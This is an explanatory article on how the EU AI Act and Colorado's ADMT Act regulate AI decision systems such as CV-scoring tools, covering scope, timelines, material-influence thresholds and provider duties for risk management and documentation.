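# High-Risk AI Decision Systems under the EU AI Act and Colorado Law: Duties, Discrimination Testing and Audits

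## What are the two laws, and when do they apply?

The EU AI Act and Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (the ADMT Act) regulate software that organisations use in decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a flat, an insurance policy or a public benefit. The EU Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also covers many other uses of AI, from faked images to medical devices. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III, a list at the back of the Act, classes hiring tools and many other kinds of decision software as high-risk. The duties for systems on that list start on 2 December 2027. Colorado's Act is much shorter and starts sooner, on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 state law on algorithmic discrimination (the 2024 Act) that never took effect.

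### What an AI decision system is

To build a tool that scores CVs, a software company collects past job applications and records of whether each applicant was rejected, interviewed or hired. A machine-learning program finds features associated with success, such as a certain degree, a job title or a long stay with one employer, and gives each a weight. The tool combines these weights to score each new CV, for example 71 out of 100. A recruiter with 600 applications and one free afternoon might read only the 30 with the highest scores. The recruiter formally still makes the decision, but the other 570 applicants have been eliminated because of their scores.

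The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This wording comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. For example, a filter that a manager programs to reject every applicant without a driving licence is probably not an AI system.

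Colorado's definition has no such requirement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became the ADMT Act, defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The driving-licence filter could well meet this definition, and so could the CV tool, even though a human recruiter makes the final choice.

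### Why lawmakers worry about it

These systems are regulated partly because of their scale. A prejudiced manager harms the applicants she reviews, but a scoring tool applies the same weights to every CV at every employer that bought it, so an applicant who scores low at one firm may get the same low score at others. The EU AI Act's preamble notes how easily AI systems spread across sectors and borders.

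The criteria can also be hidden. The applicant gets a rejection email that gives no reason, and often the recruiter could not give one either, because a calculation produced the weights and no person chose them. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it listed a lack of transparency among the risks that the high-risk rules address, along with bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy.

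The bias usually comes from the past decisions. Suppose an employer spent ten years hiring mostly men. A program that selects CVs resembling those of past hires will then partly select for men. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not fix this, because first names, hobbies, schools and career breaks carry much of the same information. *Recital 57* of the EU Act (a recital is a numbered paragraph of reasons at the front of an EU law) describes how tools used in recruitment, promotion and dismissal can carry old discrimination into new decisions, for example against women, disabled people, and people of a particular age, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation (the Omnibus from here on), gives the example of biased scoring tools for permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

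In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), James Coleman, the president of the Colorado senate and a sponsor of the ADMT Act, says he applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job as James and got it. This is one man's account of a human employer, so it isn't evidence about software, but a program trained on that employer's files would have learned from a rejected applicant named Rashad and a successful one named James.

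### The people and the terms

The company that built the CV tool is the *provider* under EU law and the *developer* under Colorado law. The employer that uses it to score applicants is the *deployer* under both. An employer that builds a tool for its own hiring and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer under EU law, and has both sets of duties. Colorado law exempts that employer from the developer's role as long as it keeps the tool in-house, so it has only the deployer's duties.

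A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Direct discrimination*, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of the characteristic, as when a hiring tool takes points off for being over 55. (American courts generally look for an intention to discriminate, while EU law does not require one.) *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact in the US, means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a tool that takes points off for any career break longer than six months does not use sex as an input, but it will mark down more women than men wherever more women stop work to raise children. Whether that is unlawful depends on whether the employer can justify the rule. An employer can easily justify requiring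 a driving licence for a delivery driver, but would find it hard to do so for an accountant.

Indirect discrimination is the harder problem for buyers of AI decision tools because the software can discriminate without mentioning the protected group. It tends to show up only when someone counts the outcomes for each group.

Both laws leave existing bans on discrimination in place. An applicant in Colorado who suspects discrimination still relies on statutes such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The ADMT Act provides that a developer or deployer may be liable under those statutes for a decision that ADMT materially influenced, and that compliance with the ADMT Act is no defence. The EU Act likewise preserves existing rights and remedies under employment, data protection and equality law. The two newer laws add rules on what developers must document, what deployers must disclose and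 who may inspect the software.

An *audit* is an examination of a system and its records against stated criteria. A provider's staff can audit the provider's own product, but an audit is independent only if the examiner is separate from both the provider and the deployer.

### Product safety in Brussels, consumer protection in Denver

Most regulators concerned about AI began with ethics guidelines and recommendations. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules instead. The EU modeled the form of those rules on its existing law for selling toys, lifts and medical devices across the single market.

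Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the EU AI Act requires the provider to show that it meets the Act's requirements through a *conformity assessment*. For some systems, an outside organisation called a *notified body* takes part. The provider then attaches the CE marking, which also appears on plugs and toys, and may sell the system anywhere in the EU. After that, a national regulator called the *market surveillance authority* can investigate systems on the market and act against those that break the rules. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU.

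The EU AI Act is meant to keep trade free between member states as much as to protect people. To prevent each state from writing its own AI law, the Act bars them from adding restrictions that it does not expressly allow.

Software that ranks people doesn't fit this scheme well. A toy with a loose battery cover is dangerous in any home, but whether a CV-ranking tool discriminates depends partly on who applies, what the job is and where the employer sets the cut-off. The provider controls none of these, which is one reason the EU Act also places duties on deployers, as ordinary product laws rarely do.

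Colorado's legislature put the ADMT Act into the state's Consumer Protection Act, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. "Consumer" here includes employees and job applicants. The duties mostly concern information. A deployer must give notice that it uses ADMT, and if the decision goes against the person (an *adverse outcome*), it must explain within thirty days what role the technology played. The person can then ask to have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision. Developers must give deployers the documentation they need to meet these duties, but no one has to demonstrate anything to a regulator before the first sale.

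Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company first gets a notice and sixty days to fix it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The two laws therefore affect the same CV tool at different stages. In the EU, its provider will need a file of evidence before the first employer buys it. In Colorado, the law's first visible effect may be a notice on a careers page. The EU approach can catch a fault before anyone loses a job over it, provided the fault is visible in advance. Colorado's approach has the advantage of starting from an actual decision about a particular person, but it relies on that person to follow up. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, so they may not be able to detect indirect discrimination, which is a pattern across many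 decisions.

### The dates

An EU regulation "enters into force" when it becomes law and "applies" when people must obey it, which can be years later. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages, with most of those for high-risk systems starting on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a delay because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers fast-tracked the change so that it would take effect before the old deadline, and it did so six days before that date.

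Colorado lawmakers had been trying to revise the 2024 Act since the governor signed it, and its sponsor later called it "pretty aggressive". Lawmakers first postponed the Act and then replaced it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the replacement as narrower, though it still has no exemption for small companies.

| Date | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Colorado | Governor Jared Polis signs the 2024 Act; the legislature later moves its start to 30 June 2026 |
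| 21 May 2024 | EU | The Council, which represents the member governments, gives the AI Act its final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado | Polis signs the ADMT Act, which repeals and replaces the 2024 Act |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado | The ADMT Act starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | Duties start for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring (old date: 2 August 2026) |
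| 2 August 2028 | EU | Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (old date: 2 August 2027) |

Colorado's ADMT Act covers every consequential decision made from 1 January 2027 onwards, however old the tool behind it. Under the EU AI Act, the start date depends on when the system went on the market. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus applies this rule to the type and model, so the provider can keep selling the unchanged tool to new customers. If an employer buys such a CV tool in 2029, neither the employer nor the provider has high-risk duties for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

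How much this exempts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change, since software rarely goes two years without changes. Summaries can misstate this test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for instance, gives the test as whether the provider has "substantially modified" the system, but the transitional rule refers to "significant changes in their designs", and "substantial modification" is a separate term that the Act defines.

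Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules that fill in the details of the state's law by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The rules were still a draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026) presented the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft kept the January date, and Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

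Much published guidance still describes the repealed Colorado law and the old EU dates. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) appeared on 8 June, more than three weeks after Polis signed the replacement. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), published a day later, correctly reported the repeal and the new date. Even the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, which gives the correct start date, uses the name "ADMT Act" for the 2024 law. The bill numbers are a safer guide. SB 24-205 is the repealed law, and SB 26-189 is the current one.

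The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, as planned. A text that gives August 2026 as the start of the Act may therefore be partly right. If it gives that date for hiring or credit tools, it was written before the Omnibus changed the date, or its author missed the change.

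## Which systems and decisions are covered?

Whether these dates matter to a company depends on what its software is for. In the EU, the provider's stated purpose for a system largely determines whether the law covers it, even before anyone uses it. In Colorado, coverage depends on how much the system's output counted in a decision about a particular person, so the same product can be covered at one employer but not at another.

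### The EU list

Most software that helps make decisions about people enters the EU AI Act's high-risk class through Annex III rather than through product law. Annex III groups high-risk uses under eight headings.

The employment heading covers tools for recruiting and selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers tools used to make decisions about promotion, dismissal and terms of work, to monitor performance, and to allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits. Because the heading includes access to self-employment, an app that allocates deliveries to freelance couriers according to their past conduct is probably high-risk too.

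The education heading covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate what students have learned, judge what level of education a person should receive, or monitor exams for cheating. Under essential services, Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals (with an exception for detecting financial fraud), risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions to grant, cut, withdraw or reclaim benefits. It also lists software that ranks emergency calls. The remaining headings are biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and border control, and courts and elections.

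The list does not cover car or home insurance. It also does not cover a private landlord's choice of tenant, unless the landlord's software in effect produces a credit score.

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants can't avoid the employment category by adding that recruiters can ignore the ranking.

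### The Article 6(3) exemption

Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. Most of the examples below come from the Act's preamble.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
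- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school could use such a tool to check whether a teacher's marks have strayed from that teacher's usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

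An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its role and even if it meets any of the four conditions for exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Most scoring tools therefore do not qualify for the exemption, because scoring a job applicant or a borrower is this kind of evaluation.

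It is less clear whether a provider that meets one condition must also show that its system poses no significant risk. Under the text, the exemption "shall apply" where any condition is met, which suggests that one condition is enough. But a regulator may read the exemption's opening words as a separate test, so a cautious provider would address both points in its file.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Before selling the system, a provider that claims it must write down its assessment, which national authorities can demand to see. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have dropped only the registration requirement, which would have made it hard for regulators to know which companies to ask for an assessment, but the Parliament and the Council kept the requirement.

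Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. The Commission missed that date, so providers had to work from the Act's text and preamble. Commission guidelines do not bind the courts, so a provider that follows an example closely could still lose a court dispute over profiling.

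### Old systems, and deployers who become providers

Under Article 111, the exemption for systems already on the market ends when their design changes significantly. Recital 177 describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a *substantial modification*, so Orrick's paraphrase of the rule is less misleading than it first seems. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

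That definition is hard to apply to old systems because they never had a conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare a change against. A security patch presumably falls outside the definition, while adding a module that scores video interviews presumably falls within it. Retraining a CV tool on three more years of hiring records is harder to classify, because the product looks the same but may rank different applicants low. Article 111 also gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, so the tools with the least evidence behind them may stay on sale the longest.

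Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that rebrands a CV tool as its own clearly meets the first condition, although the employer and the vendor can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. A deployer is more likely to become a provider by accident when it changes a system's purpose. For example, if a personnel department in Lyon takes a general-purpose chatbot sold as a writing assistant, writes instructions for ranking applicants, and connects it to the company's inbox, the employer has arguably become the provider of a recruitment system.

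The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores such a ban would have a provider's duties without the right to the documents it needs to meet them.

### Colorado's seven domains

The ADMT Act covers consequential decisions in education, employment, housing, finance and lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The decision may concern access, eligibility, selection or pay. Decisions about price or other terms are covered only where a difference in those terms is likely to limit access or effectively deny it. The Act also applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes.

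| Decision | EU Annex III | Colorado ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or dismissing an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Targeting a job advertisement | Yes | No, advertising is excluded |
| Managing a freelance worker | Yes, where listed tasks such as monitoring are involved | No, unless employment may result |
| Renting a private flat | Only through credit scoring | Yes, if the home is in Colorado |
| Lending to an individual | Yes | Yes |
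| Pricing car insurance | No | Named, but most insurers count as compliant |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Yes | Named, but most insurers count as compliant |
| Granting a public benefit | Yes | Yes, for essential benefits |

The employment law firm Littler concludes in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* that the Act excludes independent contractors and people who live outside Colorado. The text supports the exclusion of contractors, since the employment domain requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship. The exclusion of nonresidents is doubtful. The Colorado General Assembly defined "consumer" to include a job applicant who lives in Colorado, but also "any individual" whose access to an opportunity in Colorado a business there evaluates. A Kansas resident who applies for a job in Denver seems to fit that definition.

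The Act also excludes a list of ordinary technologies, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It does not cover routine scheduling, customer service triage, content moderation, fraud prevention or anti-money-laundering controls. A separate exclusion covers tools that a person uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

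A separate exclusion covers general chatbots if no one markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. An employer that breaks the policy to score applicants probably can't rely on this exclusion, because the employer then intends the chatbot for a forbidden use.

Under Colorado law, anyone who deliberately modifies a tool so that it becomes covered also counts as a developer. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reported that the attorney general's August draft rules extended obligations to "midstream developers". But an employer that adapts a chatbot only for its own hiring keeps the in-house exemption and has only a deployer's duties, unlike a similar employer in Lyon.

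### Insurers, hospitals and medical devices

Two of the seven domains cover much less than they appear to. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms count as complying with the ADMT Act in their insurance business, but the Act applies in full when they use software to choose their own staff.

A similar exemption applies to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which are mainly health-care providers and health plans. The Act's main duties do not apply to these entities, or to contractors for the services they provide to those entities, except in employment decisions. A health-care provider is exempt only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company working from another state may not qualify.

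An exempt hospital must still tell patients in a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. If covered software helps decide who gets financial assistance or discounted care, the hospital must also disclose the software's role, the types of information it used, and how to seek a correction or, where applicable, a human review. The hospital may disclose this in advance or in a notice within thirty days of an adverse outcome.

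Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees are also exempt from these duties, as is the research and development it oversees at drug and device makers. None of these health-care exemptions applies to the section on liability for discrimination, so a hospital can avoid most of the ADMT Act's paperwork and still face a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination law.

### How much influence is enough?

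ADMT used in one of the remaining decisions is "covered ADMT" only if it *materially influences* the decision. Under the statute, its output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

Those words do not make clear whether the law covers the most common arrangement in hiring, in which a recruiter looks at a score and then at other things. In August 2026 the attorney general asked the public to choose between two readings, which the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) calls Standard 1 and Standard 2. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

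Standard 1 set the lower threshold. A factor would escape only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, and it would not escape merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, the higher threshold, an output would count only if it was a "substantial factor", and it might fail that test if independent information played a significantly larger role. (The 2024 Act used the same phrase more loosely. As Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains, a system there only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering it.)

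Both versions would presume that an output such as a score or a recommendation had material influence if three conditions were met: it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what the decision-maker saw, and the decision was consistent with it. The versions differed over how a company could rebut this presumption. For example, a recruiter might see a score of 41, read the applicant's CV, hold an interview and reject the applicant. Under the lower threshold, the employer's best evidence would be a judgment that the recruiter recorded before seeing the score, or a documented cut-off that determined the outcome. Under the higher threshold, it could be enough that the recruiter independently analysed substantial information that supported the decision, understood the subject, and had the authority to decide either way.

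Business groups pressed for the higher threshold or a stricter one. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, pointed to California, whose rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California's test for human involvement resembles Colorado's higher threshold, since both depend on whether a reviewer understands the matter, analyses other information and can change the result.

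The presumption drew the sharper objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that agreement between a tool and a person does not show that the tool caused the decision. If a tool and a recruiter each picked 30 of 600 applicants at random, they would still agree on about 543 applicants, because both would reject nearly everyone. Agreement on a rejection is therefore very weak evidence that the tool influenced the person.

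On the consumer side, the privacy research centre EPIC and its allies CFA and Fairplay welcomed the rule-making in their *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). In October, EPIC reported that the three had urged stronger rules.

The best argument for a low threshold is that the employer controls the evidence. An employer can record whether the recruiter read the CV or only the score, but a rejected applicant has no way to find out. The threshold also determines who receives a notice and an explanation, so if an employer wrongly concludes that its tool had no material influence, the applicant may never learn that a tool was used. However, a threshold low enough to cover every case in which a recruiter glanced at a score would give employers little reason to pay for careful human review, since they would owe the same notices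 either way. A presumption of material influence that employers can rebut with good records seems a reasonable answer to both concerns, though it will favour employers with good paperwork.

The interim draft of 6 October adopted the higher threshold and kept the presumption, including the condition that the decision be consistent with the output. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, welcomed the threshold but asked the department to remove that condition, which he said "penalizes accuracy". He also wanted the rules to confirm that tools applying cut-offs written by people are not covered ADMT.

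*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, and added on 3 December that they were not yet final. According to the adopted text it quotes, the presumption applies when a tool produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The presumption no longer seems to require that the decision be consistent with the output, though an employer can now cite a decision that went against the output as evidence against it. If so, the deletion the Chamber asked for widened the presumption.

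The evidence that the adopted rules accept otherwise resembles the higher threshold, but the person deciding must also have had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

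### One CV tool in Lyon and Denver

Suppose a company sells the same CV-scoring tool to employers in Lyon and Denver. At each, as in the earlier example, a recruiter reads only the 30 top-ranked CVs out of 600. She then interviews some of those applicants and decides whom to hire.

The Lyon tool is high-risk because its purpose is to filter applications and evaluate candidates. The exemption is unavailable because a score that predicts job performance is profiling. The tool would still be high-risk if the recruiter read all 600 CVs. The provider could rely only on the Article 111 exemption for old designs.

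In Denver, whether the law covers the decision can differ between applicants. The recruiter never opened 570 of the CVs, so the employer has no evidence of independent review, and the tool materially influenced those rejections. For an applicant who was interviewed and then lost to a stronger candidate, the presumption still applies, but the interview notes may rebut it. If they do, the employer may owe that person no explanation of the tool's role. But the employer must give notice before it uses covered ADMT, when it doesn't yet know whom the recruiter will interview, so in practice it has to notify everyone.

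Now suppose the tool only summarises each applicant's past jobs, dates, qualifications and languages in five lines, and displays the summaries in the order the applications arrived. In Lyon, the tool still works on job applications, so the provider should assume that Annex III applies and rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks. The provider must document and register that claim, which is valid as long as the summaries stick to facts. If a summary includes a line such as "strong leadership potential, may lack commitment", it evaluates the person, and the tool is then profiling applicants and is high-risk.

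In Denver, the factual version falls under the exclusion for tools that solely summarise or present information, so the seller has nothing to register. The evaluative version probably falls outside the exclusion, because the August draft's presumption extended to any "other inference", which it defined to include an opinion, a characterisation or a non-objective conclusion. Sorting the summaries by quality of match would also bring the tool within the law's scope, because that is a ranking.

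The recruiter can also undo the seller's careful design by how she uses the summaries. If she has a chatbot pick the best 30 of the 600 summaries, her employer in Denver becomes the deployer of a covered ADMT. The seller of the summariser probably has no new duties, because it never offered the tool for ranking. If she does the same in Lyon, her employer may become the provider of a high-risk AI system.

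## What must the maker of a high-risk system do under the EU AI Act?

The company that sells the CV tool to employers in Lyon has two main duties under the EU AI Act. It must look for and reduce the tool's risks to people for as long as the tool is on the market. It must also document the tool well enough for a regulator to check it and for an employer to use it properly.

### Managing the risks

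Article 9 sets out the risk management process, which the Omnibus left unchanged. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes "a continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the system's life. Other articles deal with particular weaknesses, such as poor training data or a lack of human oversight. Article 9 also covers any risk that remains once the provider has met those requirements.

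The provider begins by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. A CV tool is unlikely to injure anyone, so nearly all its risks concern rights, such as non-discrimination and data protection. The tool might mark down career breaks, fail to recognise foreign degrees, or scramble the text of a two-column CV. If it also scores applicants for apprenticeships, the provider has to consider its effect on people under 18. The provider only has to cover risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it can leave out, for example, the risk created when an employer advertises jobs only to friends of its staff.

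The provider must then estimate how serious each risk is, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, a recruiter might treat a score of 71 as better than a 70 when the difference is noise, or an employer might use a tool built for office jobs to rank warehouse applicants. Once the tool is on sale, the provider must add any risks it finds by monitoring real use. If employers report that graduates of a newly merged university all score badly, the provider must add that problem to the risk file.

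The provider then chooses measures in the order of preference set by Article 9. It should first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. Controls for risks that design cannot eliminate come next, followed by information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. A provider that could stop its model from using career breaks therefore can't just warn deployers in the manual.

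A provider would be unwise to assume that it can leave risks from misuse unaddressed. Read literally, the step on measures covers only risks from intended use, but a later paragraph extends the duty to reduce risk by design to all risks "identified and evaluated" in the process.

Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system overall. Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider does so first, and a regulator may disagree later.

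The provider tests the system alongside these steps and must do so before it goes on sale. It has to set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so that it can't wait for the results and then choose the measure that makes the system look best. It may also test on real applicants before launch, under the separate safeguards of Article 60.

Suppose the provider collects the files of 20 past vacancies with 600 applications each. It pays experienced recruiters to read all 12,000 CVs and choose the best 30 for each vacancy, which gives 600 strong CVs. Of these, 100 show a career break longer than six months. The provider then counts how many of the 600 the tool leaves out of its top 30 for each vacancy. The resulting entry in the risk file might look like this, with invented figures.

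| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool marks down career breaks, so strong applicants, more of them women, miss the shortlist |
| Right at stake | Non-discrimination |
| Conditions of use | Recruiters rarely open CVs below the top 30 |
| First test | The tool misses 50 of 100 strong CVs with a break (50%) and 150 of 500 without (30%) |
| Severity | Serious: the applicant loses a chance at the job and probably never learns why |
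| Design measure | Remove the length of breaks from the inputs and retrain |
| Control | Show recruiters a random sample of CVs from below the top 30 |
| Information | Describe the remaining weakness in the instructions |
| Threshold for the retest | A gap of no more than 5 percentage points |
| Retest | 35 of 100 with a break (35%), 155 of 500 without (31%): pass |
| Remaining risk | Head of product accepts it; review after six months of use |

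A gap of 4 points remains because other inputs, such as total years of experience, still carry some information about breaks. The pass is also uncertain. With only 100 strong CVs in the smaller group, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 14. Halving that margin would take four times as many CVs, which at three minutes each would raise the recruiters' total reading time from 600 hours to 2,400. Article 9 does not specify how certain the provider has to be.

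### What the provider has to produce

The risk file is part of the *technical documentation*, which Article 11 requires the provider to prepare before the system goes on sale and to keep up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and versions, how the provider built it, where the training data came from, signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people.

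The provider must also state in the file what it designed the system to optimise. This may be especially revealing for a CV tool. If the training data recorded only whom recruiters invited to interview, a high score predicts that a past recruiter would have invited the applicant, whereas many buyers will assume it predicts good work.

A provider that builds its tool on another company's language model may not know enough to fill in these pages. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier and the provider specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty, which may give a start-up more bargaining power with a large supplier.

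Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, in enough detail to trace how it has worked and to spot risks. It prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so the maker of a CV tool must decide what to log. A useful log would hold the time, the tool's version, the CV, the score, the rank and whether the recruiter opened the file. A log with only the time and the score would do little to explain later why the tool ranked an applicant 412th.

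The employer gets the instructions for use, but not normally the technical documentation. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to RGPD's copy of *Article 13*. They must cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions that may reduce that accuracy, foreseeable misuse, and the arrangements for human oversight. For the CV tool, the provider might explain that the tool found 68% of strong applicants in tests on office jobs, that the provider has not tested it on other work, and that small differences between scores mean little.

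The technical documentation must include the system's performance for particular groups, but the instructions need to give it only "when appropriate". An employer might therefore buy the tool without seeing the figures on career breaks, and would be wise to ask for them.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust system copes with errors and faults. The CV tool should give the same CV the same score whether it arrives as a Word file or a PDF. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists attacks that the provider must guard against, including corrupted training data and inputs crafted to mislead the system. A job applicant can craft such an input by pasting the job advertisement into their CV in white text. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these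 provisions and notes that researchers have paid them little attention.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides possible checks on these requirements into controls, which examine procedures and records, and tests, which measure what the system does. Five of the paper's seven checks on robustness and accuracy are tests, such as feeding the system extreme cases or checking that its stated confidence matches its performance, but all seven checks on human oversight are controls. A provider that followed this scheme could complete the oversight part of its file without measuring whether a recruiter catches the tool's mistakes.

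Article 17 requires a *quality management system*, which concerns the company more than the tool. It consists of written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, record-keeping and incident reporting, and it must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can mostly rely on the governance rules it already follows under financial services law, but it must still meet Article 17's requirements on risk management, monitoring and serious incidents.

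Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

These remedies suit products better than decisions. If an update in March makes the CV tool ignore foreign degrees and the provider notices in May, it can quickly restore the old version. But applicants whom employers rejected in April stay rejected, because Article 20 does not require anyone to tell them or rescore their CVs. An employer that learns of the fault could reopen those applications, but that depends on its goodwill or on other law.

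### Relief for smaller firms

The final text of the Omnibus, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), reduces some of this work for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and small mid-caps have fewer than 750, with limits on turnover or assets as well. Both may simplify their technical documentation by using a form that the Commission must create. Only SMEs may simplify parts of the quality management system, and only if they have no partner or linked companies. Before the Omnibus, only firms with fewer than ten staff had that option.

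Small mid-caps also get the lower ceiling on fines that SMEs already had. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs and small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €100 million can be fined at most €3 million.

The regulation gives providers of every size more flexibility in monitoring after sale, because the Commission will now publish a voluntary template for the monitoring plan instead of a compulsory one. The law firm Cooley lists this flexibility among the benefits for small mid-caps, but it is not limited to them.

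None of this changes what Articles 9 and 15 require. A three-person start-up may fill in a shorter form, but it must make the same judgments about risk and accuracy as a multinational, with far less money to pay for 600 hours of CV reading.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

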